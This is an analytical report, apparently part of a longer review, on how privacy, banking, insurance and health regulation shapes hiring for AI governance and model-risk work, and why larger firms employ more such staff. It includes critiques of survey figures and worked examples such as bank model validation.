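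Yener and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Caitlin Fennessy of the IAPP, which estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered a data protection officer. The number of officers could be far lower, because the GDPR lets a group of companies share one officer and lets any organisation hire an outside contractor. If officers served an average of between six and seven organisations each, the forecast 75,000 would be enough for all 500,000. The true average isn't known, so we can't tell from these figures whether the forecast was too low.

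Many of the data protection officers also had other duties, and some were not new, because Germany already required many companies to have one before the GDPR. If an office manager at a small firm took on the title in 2018, that would count as one registered officer, even though the firm might not have hired anyone.

The IAPP's membership suggests more modest growth in the profession. It rose from 30,000 in 2017 to more than 50,000 in 2019, according to Yener and colleagues. Many privacy staff never join, and some of the new members may have joined because of new laws outside Europe. Still, the figures support the view that the GDPR created a lot of work, but not that it created half a million jobs.

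The AI Act's effect on jobs will be harder to count because no job title corresponds to its duties. Much of the work may go to staff hired to comply with the GDPR. Yener and colleagues examined 1,143 US privacy postings from summer 2025, found that more than half mentioned AI, and concluded that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy roles. However, they searched the whole description for terms such as "machine learning", so a posting could count even if the term appeared only where the employer described its own products. The finding is good evidence that AI and privacy work overlap, but it doesn't show that half of privacy staff govern AI.

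The same data offer slight evidence that laws can affect hiring abroad. All the jobs were in the US, but twenty of the postings were for data protection officers or data protection managers. The title "data protection officer" comes from the GDPR. American companies with European customers presumably need someone to do that job, and may find it convenient to use the European title.

### Did regulation's effect on hiring jump from 40% to 95%?

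The most dramatic figure on regulation and hiring is from cybersecurity, where the share of organisations that say regulation affects their hiring supposedly rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026. It comes from *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and GIAC, its certification arm.

The rules in the survey are not AI laws. The most common were:

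- NIS2, an EU directive on the security of critical services (30%)
- CMMC, a security standard for US defence contractors (29%)
- DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms (26%)
- DoD 8140, which sets qualifications for US military cyber staff and contractors (24%)
- disclosure rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (21%)

The 95% also includes 27% who reported only a "slight" effect. The share who reported a moderate, significant or extreme effect was 68%.

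On another question in the same survey, which asked respondents to tick the rules that had affected their hiring, 38% chose "no impact". That leaves 62% who reported an effect, far fewer than the 95% who did so when asked about its size. People who ticked "no impact" may not have answered the question about size, or some people who couldn't name a rule may still have felt that regulation had a slight effect.

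If the 40% from 2025 came from a question like the one that produced 62%, the comparable increase would be 22 points, not 55. A change of question could therefore plausibly explain much of the jump, but only the 2025 questionnaire could confirm it. The sample also changed, from nearly 3,400 cybersecurity and HR managers in 2025, according to the SANS Institute, to 947 respondents in 2026. Both samples are too large for chance to explain a 55-point jump, but a different mix of countries or industries could explain part of it.

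Some of the increase is probably real. The US defence department began including CMMC requirements in new contracts in November 2025, between the two reports. The share of organisations that said regulation had created a need for specialists in new roles rose from 23% to 53%, and the share reporting extra hiring for existing skills rose from 26% to 40%. As in AI governance, the most common effect in 2026 was still to add new skills to existing roles, which 54% reported.

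GIAC's *Regulation is Reshaping the Cyber Workforce* repeats the 95% and recommends GIAC's own certificates as a way to show that staff are ready. GIAC sells those certificates, so it benefits if employers think that regulation now drives hiring. The survey is useful evidence that security managers feel more pressure from regulation than before, but it can't show that demand for AI governance staff has more than doubled.

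### Comparing places and dates

The best test of whether laws cause hiring would compare similar employers under different laws, or the same employers before and after a law. Few such comparisons exist for AI governance.

The cybersecurity survey allows a rough comparison of how regulations affect hiring inside and outside the regions that introduced them. Slides in NIST's *Preparing Tomorrow’s Workforce* (2026) show that 46% of European respondents said the EU's NIS2 directive had affected their hiring, compared with 30% worldwide. About 16% of respondents were in Europe, which implies roughly 27% in the rest of the world. For CMMC, a US defence contracting requirement, the figures were 38% in the US and 29% worldwide. In the 2025 survey, nearly half of European organisations said that regulatory directives influenced their hiring, compared with 40% worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's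 *Europe leads shift from cyber security ‘headcount gap’ to skills-based hiring*.

These differences are in the direction we would expect if laws create demand. But 27% is a surprisingly high share of respondents outside Europe to say that a European directive affects their hiring. Some will work for multinationals or supply European customers, while others may have ticked any rule they had heard of. The answers are also opinions about causes, and managers who want a bigger budget have a reason to say that regulation affects their hiring.

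The evidence on AI governance is even weaker. The wide gap between Ireland and Sweden in Axipro's study can't be due to the AI Act alone, because the Act applies to both countries on the same timetable.

### Why did demand rise before the duties applied?

Wiese and colleagues found that the share of US AI job postings asking for ethics or governance skills grew between 2018 and 2023. The EU's AI Act can't explain the start of that growth, because the European Commission didn't propose it until April 2021. Its later effect on American employers was probably small, since its high-risk duties still don't apply. Several other explanations fit the growth better.

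**Privacy law.** The GDPR took effect at the start of this period, and California's privacy law followed in 2020. More than 20 US states now have comprehensive privacy laws, according to Yener and colleagues. Because of its keywords, the study of US postings could have counted jobs created by these laws as demand for AI ethics or governance. Privacy law is probably the strongest legal explanation for the early growth.

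**Preparation for AI laws.** Most organisations in the IAPP's spring 2024 survey were working on AI governance before the AI Act entered into force, including some that did not yet use AI. Those not yet using AI presumably expected to use it, expected rules about it, or both. Providers in particular have reason to prepare early, because they need records from the beginning of a system's development. The EU explained the delay by saying that late standards had made compliance harder than expected, which also suggests that companies had begun to prepare.

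Companies would test some AI systems to avoid losses even if no AI law existed. A retailer, for example, would test an agent that issues refunds because mistakes cost money. A hospital can be sued over a harmful decision whether or not software helped make it. Older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and negligence still apply to AI, so it is hard to separate legal compliance from ordinary caution.

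**More AI.** As companies adopted more AI systems, some growth in governance jobs would have followed even if no law had changed.

All four probably contributed, but existing data can't show how much each did. Laws may have more clearly influenced which departments do the work. Companies that see AI governance mainly as a legal problem would put risk and compliance departments in charge of it, and the Stanford and McKinsey survey found that more companies had those departments in charge in 2025. But a company might also choose this just because its risk department is capable.

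Researchers could use the Digital Omnibus, which delays the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, to test how much hiring is preparation for a legal deadline. They could compare providers of high-risk systems with similar companies outside those rules, before and after the EU decided on the delay. Measuring governance postings as a share of each company's AI postings would keep a general boom or slump in AI hiring from distorting the result. If governance hiring slowed only at the providers of high-risk systems, the deadline must have mattered. If it continued at the same pace in both groups, customers, older laws and the companies' own caution would be better explanations.

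## Which regulated industries hire most, and why?

The finance and insurance sector has the highest share of US job postings that ask for AI ethics or governance skills. Supervision is probably one reason, because examiners have for 15 years expected banks to employ people who check models they didn't build. But regulation doesn't explain the whole ranking. The information sector is second, though its rules are much lighter, and health care is outside the top four despite having some of the heaviest rules.

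### The industry ranking

Wiese and colleagues ranked industries by the share of their postings that asked for these skills. The order was the same for ethics as for governance:

1. Finance and insurance
2. Information, which includes software publishing, telecoms and media
3. Manufacturing
4. Professional, scientific and technical services

Even after doubling since 2018, the shares in these industries were only about half of one percent in 2023, or one vacancy in 200.

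Because these are shares of every vacancy, including those for bank tellers and factory workers, an industry can rank high just because it hires a lot of AI staff. Here is an invented example:

| | Software companies | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All postings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AI postings | 5,000 | 500 |
| AI postings that ask for governance skills | 400 | 100 |
| Governance share of all postings | 0.4% | 0.1% |
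| Governance share of AI postings | 8% | 20% |

The software companies would rank far above the hospitals by Wiese and colleagues' measure, even though the hospitals ask for governance skills in a much larger share of their AI jobs.

Stanford's AI Index for 2024 can be used to partly correct for differences in AI hiring between sectors. It found that 4.6% of postings in the information sector listed AI skills in 2023, compared with 2.9% in finance and insurance. Finance came first for ethics and governance skills even though it hired relatively fewer AI staff. Dividing each sector's share of postings that listed ethics and governance skills by its share that listed AI skills suggests that AI vacancies in finance were more than one and a half times as likely to list ethics and governance skills as those in information. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different lists of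 AI skills.

We would expect this difference if regulation mattered, but some of it may come from vocabulary, because banks use governance keywords such as "compliance" in all sorts of job adverts. Finance also ranked first on the ethics keywords, which include fewer typical banking terms, so vocabulary probably isn't the whole explanation.

The occupations that require these skills also fit the regulatory explanation. Financial specialists had the highest share of postings with AI governance skills in 2023, and financial risk specialists and statisticians were also in the top five. Banks employ people in these kinds of occupations to check models. Computer and information research scientists had the highest share of postings with ethics skills, at nearly 5%, compared with just over 2% for financial specialists.

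The number of governance jobs in an industry depends on its total vacancies as well as the share that involve governance. If hospitals and clinics posted three times as many vacancies as banks and insurers, they would advertise more governance jobs even with half the share. Wiese and colleagues found tens of thousands of postings outside the top four industries, including in health care.

The categories are also broad. One covers both banks and insurers, and manufacturing combines makers of aircraft and medical devices, whose products need official approval, with makers of computers, whose products mostly don't.

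To isolate the effect of supervision, researchers could compare a bank with an online lender of similar size that also uses a model to score personal loan applications. Laws against discrimination in lending cover both, but bank examiners visit only the bank. If the bank had many more people checking its model, supervision would be a likely cause. Researchers could also compare banks just above and just below a size threshold in the rules, such as the one US regulators created in April 2026, before and after it was introduced.

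### Banks and model risk management

Banks relied on statistical models long before the current wave of AI, and US supervisors had issued guidance on checking them by 2000. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the version that shaped today's jobs, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that came with it.

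Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The agencies wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Each affects whom a bank employs:

- **Incentives.** People challenge a model more readily when they are separate from its developers, so a bank needs a second team.
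- **Competence.** Reviewers need technical knowledge and modelling skills, so a bank can't give the whole job to lawyers or general auditors.
- **Influence.** Reviewers need enough authority to make developers change the model, so some of them have to be senior.

The agencies also said banks shouldn't leave this to the staff who use a model, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many.

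The guidance wasn't law, but it set out what examiners expected to see at banks. It defined a model as any quantitative method that turned data into estimates, so it also covered machine learning. When banks started to use machine learning for lending and fraud detection, they already had a department to check it.

### The 2026 revision

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring but is looser in several ways. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Federal Reserve and the OCC previously had no size threshold, while the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted the guidance in 2017.

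| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Independence | Separation from developers strengthens challenge | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective, but rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
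| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Banks that don't follow it | Fall short of what supervisors expect | Face no criticism for that alone |

As an exception to the last row, supervisors can act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

Most US banks are far below the $30 billion threshold. In 2025, the OCC had already told small banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a booklet for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

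The exclusion applies only to generative and agentic AI, so a machine learning model that scores loan applications is still covered. A chatbot that summarises loan files is not covered, but the agencies expect the bank's general risk management to cover its risks. They also planned to ask the public for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI systems. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary chatbots. The framework's 16 components include human oversight, testing, vendors and internal audit. Examiners are to focus mostly on what could go wrong, and less on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

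According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may consider. For example, a bank may record an agent's purpose, the data it can read, the actions it can take and when a person must review them. A bank that expects questions about this will want someone who can answer them, even if it has no duty to keep the record.

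Bank examiners seem to be asking more questions about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials could reach many banks that the April guidance leaves out. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

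At the same time, federal regulators have made it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to drop those policies because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Banks that face more questions but weaker consequences may hire more staff to prepare answers, or hire fewer because poor answers carry less risk.

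### The British version

Britain has been moving towards firmer expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover:

1. identifying models and classifying them by risk
2. governance
3. development, implementation and use
4. independent validation
5. measures to limit the risk when a model performs badly

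The principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They do not cover a small bank that uses the standard formulas, even if it uses AI to decide who gets a loan.

Under the policy introduced by the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23*, each firm makes a named senior manager responsible for model risk and reports to its audit committee on the effectiveness of its controls over models used in financial reporting. British regulators can fine senior managers personally, so that manager has a strong reason to ask for enough staff.

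On 16 April 2026, the day before the US agencies issued their looser guidance, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) began to expect firms to also assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 (*LIAF01/26*, 2026). Stress tests estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. The PRA described the change as a way to make firms more efficient as well as more accountable, so it won't necessarily create extra work.

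The PRA also applies SS1/23 to AI, and discussed this with the chief risk officers of 21 firms in October 2025. Banks and insurers supported the PRA's approach to AI at later meetings, according to the Bank of England (2026). Firms have a reason to avoid criticising their supervisor, but large banks may also prefer broad principles because they can adapt their existing validation teams.

### An example: a credit-scoring model

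Suppose a US bank with $80 billion in assets wants to use machine learning to decide who gets a personal loan. The guidance leaves the details to the bank, but the work would typically go as follows.

1. **Development: data scientists in the lending business.** They write down what the model is for, which is to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years. They train it on past loans, then test it on loans they held back and on loans from a later period.
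2. **Classification: a model risk manager.** The manager adds the model to the bank's inventory and decides how much checking it needs. This one will affect $2 billion of lending, so it gets a full review.
3. **Independent validation: model validators.** These people had no part in building the model. They question the choice of data, compare the results with those of a simpler model and try to find where it fails. They might discover that most of the training data comes from years of low unemployment, so that the model underestimates defaults in a recession. The developers then have to fix this or the bank has to limit the model's use.
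4. **Fair-lending review: compliance analysts and lawyers.** They check whether the model treats groups of applicants differently without good reason, and whether the bank can give refused applicants specific reasons, as federal law requires.
5. **Approval: a committee of senior managers, usually from risk, lending and compliance.** They may approve the model with conditions, such as a maximum loan of $20,000 for the first six months.
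6. **Monitoring: the lending team, with the validators checking its reports.** If the model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 6% do, the bank has to adjust or rebuild it.
7. **Audit: internal auditors.** They don't validate the model again. They check whether the validators were rigorous and whether anyone enforced the $20,000 limit.

For the fair-lending review, analysts often estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses, because lenders generally can't ask personal-loan applicants their race. Suppose the model would approve 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 45 / 60, or 0.75. Analysts often look more closely at ratios below 0.8, a rule of thumb from employment law. If removing one variable raises the ratio to 0.85 and hardly affects accuracy, the bank has a good reason to remove it.

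Legal pressure to run this test has weakened. In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for "disparate impact", which means unequal results from a rule that appears neutral. National banks still may not discriminate intentionally, but whether they check for unequal results now depends more on state laws and their own caution.

Validation can support a permanent team because a bank has many models and has to recheck them as conditions change. A bank therefore wouldn't normally hire a validator for just one project. A hypothetical bank that reviews each of its 300 important models every three years does 100 reviews a year. If each review takes one person eight weeks, that is 800 weeks of work a year, or about 18 full-time validators. The US guidance sets neither a review schedule nor a number of staff.

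A bank that bought the model from a vendor would avoid much of the first step but little of the rest. The vendor may refuse to share its code or data, so the bank's validators would have to rely more on testing the model's results. The US agencies expect banks to validate purchased models too, although outside firms can do the work.

Most of these roles are in AI assurance or AI governance. Regulatory expectations become vaguer if a bank replaces its scoring model with an agent that reads documents, contacts the applicant and recommends a decision. The April guidance doesn't cover such a system, and the OCC suggests only that some of the same principles may help.

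### Insurance

In the US, states regulate most insurance. In December 2023, the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states had issued it by the end of 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for their use of AI, with senior managers responsible for it. The programme covers testing, records and systems from outside suppliers. The bulletin also lists the documents that state examiners may request.

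When a car insurer wants to use AI to set prices, actuaries and data scientists build the model and test how well it predicts claims. A second actuary or a validator checks their work, and compliance staff look for data that could stand in for race. A filing specialist then submits the prices to each state, and in some states the insurer must wait for approval before using them. After that, managers watch complaints and claims, and internal auditors check the records that a state examiner might want to see.

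Insurers already employed most of the people who now do their AI safety work. Actuaries have always had to justify prices with data, so some of this work extends what they already did and won't show up in job postings.

A few states go further than the bulletin:

- Colorado has required life insurers since 2023 to govern and test their use of outside consumer data and algorithms, and extended the rules to car and health insurers in 2025. Its original regulation called for a group with members from departments such as legal, compliance, actuarial and data science. Insurers also report to the state regularly.
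- New York's regulator told insurers in 2024 that they should test such systems for unfair discrimination before using them, and keep testing them afterwards.
- California has barred health insurers since 2025 from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified clinician must decide.

Colorado's rules create recurring work for governance staff, because an insurer has to collect evidence for each new report. California's rules mainly create work for doctors, who wouldn't be counted as holding AI governance jobs.

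No good figures exist for how many people insurers employ to do this. Wiese and colleagues' top-ranked category includes both insurers and banks, so insurers could be hiring much less than the category average. Insurance rules are newer than the banking guidance and vary more from state to state. An insurer that operates nationally may find it simplest to meet the strictest state's rules everywhere, so one state's law could create jobs in another.

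### Health care

In health care, the maker of a system and the hospital that uses it have different duties.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks many kinds of medical AI before companies can sell them, and its list had more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to products already on sale. Some software that advises doctors is exempt if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

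When a company develops a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, engineers build it and clinical researchers compare its results with those of radiologists. A regulatory affairs specialist assembles the evidence and answers the FDA's questions. Once the program is on sale, quality staff collect complaints and report serious injuries.

Updates used to be a particular problem for AI, because a significant change could require a new application. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a company can use its first application to describe planned changes and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees, the company can retrain the model within those limits without applying again. This moves some of the work from occasional applications to continuous testing by the company's own staff.

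Unlike the AI Act, EU medical device law requires manufacturers to have at least one qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, though small firms can use someone outside the company.

The rules for hospitals are much less detailed. A 2024 US federal rule required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use in patient care. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals test AI tools on their own patients and monitor the tools.

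At a hospital, a committee might decide whether to buy the stroke-detection program. A senior radiologist would judge whether it is useful, and a specialist in clinical data would test it on the hospital's own scans, since it may perform worse with different scanners or patients. The radiology department would then watch for strokes the program missed. Most of these people would do this alongside their usual jobs.

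Many hospitals seem to do less. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of US hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. The survey didn't cover how many staff did this work, but hospitals that don't test their models probably haven't hired many people to do so.

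Health care is heavily regulated but can rank low for AI safety hiring, partly because most of its rules concern treatments, staff and patient records rather than how a hospital oversees its software. The strictest checks on medical AI fall on device makers, whose vacancies would usually count as manufacturing.

### Inspection, approval and liability

These industries use different mixes of three legal mechanisms, which tend to create different kinds of work.

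| Mechanism | Main examples | When the company needs evidence | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors inspect | Banks, and insurers to some extent | Whenever examiners ask | Permanent validation, risk and audit teams |
| Officials approve before sale | Medical devices, some insurance prices | Before launch and before major changes | Projects and consultancy, with a smaller permanent quality team |
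| Courts or regulators act after harm | Hospitals, lenders and most other companies | After a complaint, injury or lawsuit | Lawyers and outside experts, sometimes followed by regular testing |

Inspection seems the most likely to create permanent jobs. A bank can't predict what examiners will ask about next, so it has to keep its records and validations up to date. Examiners may also want to speak to the people who did the checks, which is difficult if those people were consultants who have since left. Finance's ranking and the occupations banks advertise for are consistent with this, but don't prove it.

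Banks also have a financial reason to check their models, because a model that underestimates defaults loses them money whether or not an examiner notices. But they have less reason to look for errors that hurt only their customers, such as refusing people who would have repaid. Avoiding losses also doesn't require a separate team with the authority to overrule the developers. Supervision probably matters most for getting banks to look for those errors and maintain such a team.

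When a product needs approval before sale, the work comes in bursts. The maker of the stroke program needs a lot of help in the months before it applies to the FDA and much less afterwards, so hiring consultants makes sense. Permanent work comes from duties that continue after approval, such as handling complaints. Frequent updates to AI products will probably increase this permanent work, because a company that retrains a model every month needs someone to test it every month.

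Liability creates the least predictable demand for this expertise. Many companies are never sued over their AI, and a manager can save money for years by assuming nothing will go wrong. But after a lawsuit, the work can become permanent. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that its lending practices, including an AI model, put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. Earnest denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires it to maintain a governance system for its models, including regular fair-lending tests. Earnest therefore needs people to run these tests, even though it isn't a bank and has no bank examiners.

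Whether a company hires permanent staff or consultants also depends on how much work it has. The bank in the example has enough for 18 validators, but a bank with ten important models, reviewed on the same schedule, would need about half of one validator's time. It would probably hire an outside firm for a few months each year, so its demand for AI assurance would appear in that firm's job postings instead of its own.

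## Why do larger firms hire more?

Larger firms hire more people for AI governance and assurance partly because they use more AI and partly because they can afford specialists. Small firms tend to add the work to an existing job or buy it from outside providers. Even the biggest teams, though, are a tiny share of all staff. Alignment research is different because frontier developers do most of it, whatever their size.

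### Team size and dedicated posts

The most detailed figures come from the IAPP's spring 2024 survey. Sentinella and colleagues mostly report which sizes of firm gave each answer. For example, firms with fewer than 100 employees made up 5% of those working on AI governance and 20% of those that weren't. Since 77% of all respondents' organisations were working on it, about 45% of these small firms must have been. The same arithmetic gives these rough figures:

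| Employees | Working on AI governance | Expected to need more than ten people for it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 45% | Under 5% |
| 100–999 | 65% | Under 5% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 80% | 20% |
| 5,000–24,999 | 80% | 20% |
| 25,000–79,999 | 95% | 30% |
| More than 80,000 | 95% | 45% |

The bottom row is based on only about 70 respondents. The sample is also weighted towards big companies, with an average of 24,565 employees, and 65% of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America. Small firms whose staff answer a privacy association's survey probably take governance more seriously than most small firms, so the true gap may be wider.

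About 98% of respondents expected to need at least one person for AI governance in the coming year, but only 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional. The share recruiting was 6% among organisations with AI governance budgets below $100,000 and 38% among those with budgets above $5 million.

Larger firms also organise the work differently. Firms where a separate ethics and compliance department led AI governance had an average of 43,460 employees, compared with 18,091 where a combined legal and compliance department led it. In smaller firms, the person in charge more often reported directly to the chief executive.

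*The AI Committee of One* (Sneider, 2026) reports that 36% of companies with up to 500 employees had a dedicated AI governance officer, compared with 62% to 64% of larger companies. The figures come from Gradient Flow and Pacific AI, which surveyed 316 respondents in early 2025. The 36% can't hold for small firms in general, because fewer than a quarter of small US firms use AI at all. The respondents must have come mostly from firms with an unusual interest in AI, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either percentage.

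CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports that Fortune 500 hiring for AI governance and model risk skills rose 81% in a year. Hiring for skills in controlling costs and protecting margins rose almost as much, by 77%. The 81% figure comes from Draup, which sells labour market data. It has no starting number and no comparison with smaller firms, so it can't show that large firms hire more.

### Official figures on AI use

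Large firms are more likely to use AI, and firms that don't use it have little to govern. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in using AI in every European country studied between 2021 and 2025.

The table combines three official surveys. The Latvian figures come from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) and the Irish ones from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. The US figures come from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), which averages the six latest rounds of a Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks.

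| Firms using AI | 250 or more employees | 50–249 | 10–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia, 2026 | 62.9% | 28.8% | 15.3% |
| Ireland, 2025 | 57.7% | 28.6% | 17.2% |
| US, to October 2026 | 40.7% | 27.9% to 33.5% | 22.1% to 23.8% |

The American question covers only the previous two weeks, so the US figures aren't directly comparable with the European ones. The gap between large and small firms is clear within each country but much narrower in the US. American firms with one to four employees (23.3%) are about as likely to use AI as those with 20 to 49.

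AI use is spreading quickly. In Germany, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, 55% of firms and 83% of those with at least 100 employees use AI, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Most firms that don't yet use AI are small, so small firms could account for much of the future growth in governance work, though perhaps not in governance jobs.

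These surveys count a firm with one chatbot the same as a bank with 500 models. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census Bureau's 2026 questions on AI, gives some idea of how widely firms use it. Among American firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, compared with 18% of all firms.

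### Four explanations

Four explanations for the extra hiring predict somewhat different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Compliance has fixed costs, such as writing a policy and setting up a list of AI systems | Teams grow more slowly than firms, so their share of staff falls with size |
| Large firms run more AI systems in more jurisdictions | Of two firms with equal staff, the one with more systems or countries has the bigger team |
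| Large firms have more to lose from lawsuits and bad publicity | Well-known firms do more than the law requires, and hire after a scandal |
| Large firms can afford specialists | Small firms do some of the work but advertise few dedicated jobs |

The most direct evidence is about specialists. Small firms are less likely to have a dedicated officer, and far more organisations need people for AI governance than are recruiting them. Sentinella and colleagues also write that large companies can split the tasks among several roles, while small ones look for one person who can do them all.

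Some evidence suggests that systems and jurisdictions matter. Organisations active in more than 60 countries made up 15% of the IAPP's sample but 27% of those that used AI for automated decisions. The recruitment company Randstad has a steering committee for uses of AI that cross borders, because the law and people's expectations differ between countries. But companies active in that many countries are usually also large, so the survey can't separate the effect of geography from that of size.

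There is little evidence on whether the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity leads larger firms to hire more. Mastercard told Sentinella and colleagues that its team concentrates on higher-risk systems, including those that could affect the company's reputation. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) takes special care with some projects that the law doesn't class as high-risk, such as those that may involve children. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company says how many people it hired as a result. It is also unclear whether these risks should matter more to larger firms. A large firm has more customers who might sue and gets more press coverage, but a single lawsuit is more likely to bankrupt a small one.

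BCG also took on a fixed cost when it built its own risk management software, after comparing the products on sale and finding that none met its needs. The cost was worthwhile because staff use the tool for every internal and client project. A firm with five AI systems would have paid about as much to build the tool but used it only five times.

### An invented example of fixed costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI governance programme needs three posts whatever the size of the firm, plus one for every 50 AI systems, and that each post costs $150,000 a year.

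| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500 | 50,000 |
| AI systems | 5 | 500 |
| Posts needed | 3 + 5/50 = 3.1 | 3 + 500/50 = 13 |
| Share of staff | 0.62% | 0.026% |
| Annual cost | $465,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Cost per AI system | $93,000 | $3,900 |

The large firm employs about four times as many people for this work as the small firm, but the small firm's burden per employee is 24 times heavier.

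The small firm is unlikely to spend $465,000 a year on overseeing five systems. It will probably buy the service, do without, or ask a manager to spend one day a week on it. One day a week is 0.2 of a post, or 0.04% of staff, which is close to the large firm's share. But it covers only about a fifteenth of the work the programme requires, and it creates no vacancy.

The IAPP survey partly fits this pattern. None of the respondents from firms with more than 80,000 employees expected to need over 100 people for AI governance, so those teams would be at most 0.125% of staff. A single person at a firm of 500 is 0.2%. But the survey counted people rather than hours, and that person may spend most of the week on other work.

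### What research on other regulation found

Nobody seems to have measured what AI governance costs firms of different sizes. The nearest substitute is research on regulation in general, which does not find that costs simply decline with firm size.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of each firm's wage bill goes to complying with regulations.

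1. They scored 19,636 tasks from a government database of occupations by whether the task involved regulation.
2. They combined the scores to estimate how much of each occupation's work is compliance. Compliance officers score highly, but so do some jobs with other main duties.
3. They applied these estimates to what employers paid people in each occupation, using a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

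On the narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. The smallest firms spent the smallest share, though they would have spent the largest if fixed costs alone explained the spending. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Relative to their wage bills, firms with about 500 employees spent 47% more than the smallest firms, and the largest firms spent about 25% more than the smallest.

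The fall after 500 employees fits the fixed-cost explanation. Large firms give more of their compliance work to specialists, whose share of it almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. Trebbi and colleagues also examined 14 million job postings from 2010 to 2014. Among postings for the same occupation, those from employers with around 800 staff asked for the most regulatory skills. An engineer at a firm of that size apparently has to handle rules that a specialist would handle at a larger one.

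The rise up to about 500 employees seems to come from lighter rules for small firms. Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks that respond to changes in the rules from tasks that respond to changes in enforcement. Rule-related tasks accounted for 97% of the difference between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. They found no sign that the pattern arises because inspectors scrutinize small firms less.

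Unlike the IAPP survey, their data allow a comparison between firms of the same size. Those operating in several US states spent a larger share on compliance than those in one state, so the number of jurisdictions matters apart from size. But the rise and fall also appeared among single-state firms, so jurisdictions can't be the whole explanation.

The study leaves out payments to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. The researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites industry surveys in which outside advisers made up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But those are industry-wide averages, and small firms probably rely on advisers more, so the study may understate their costs.

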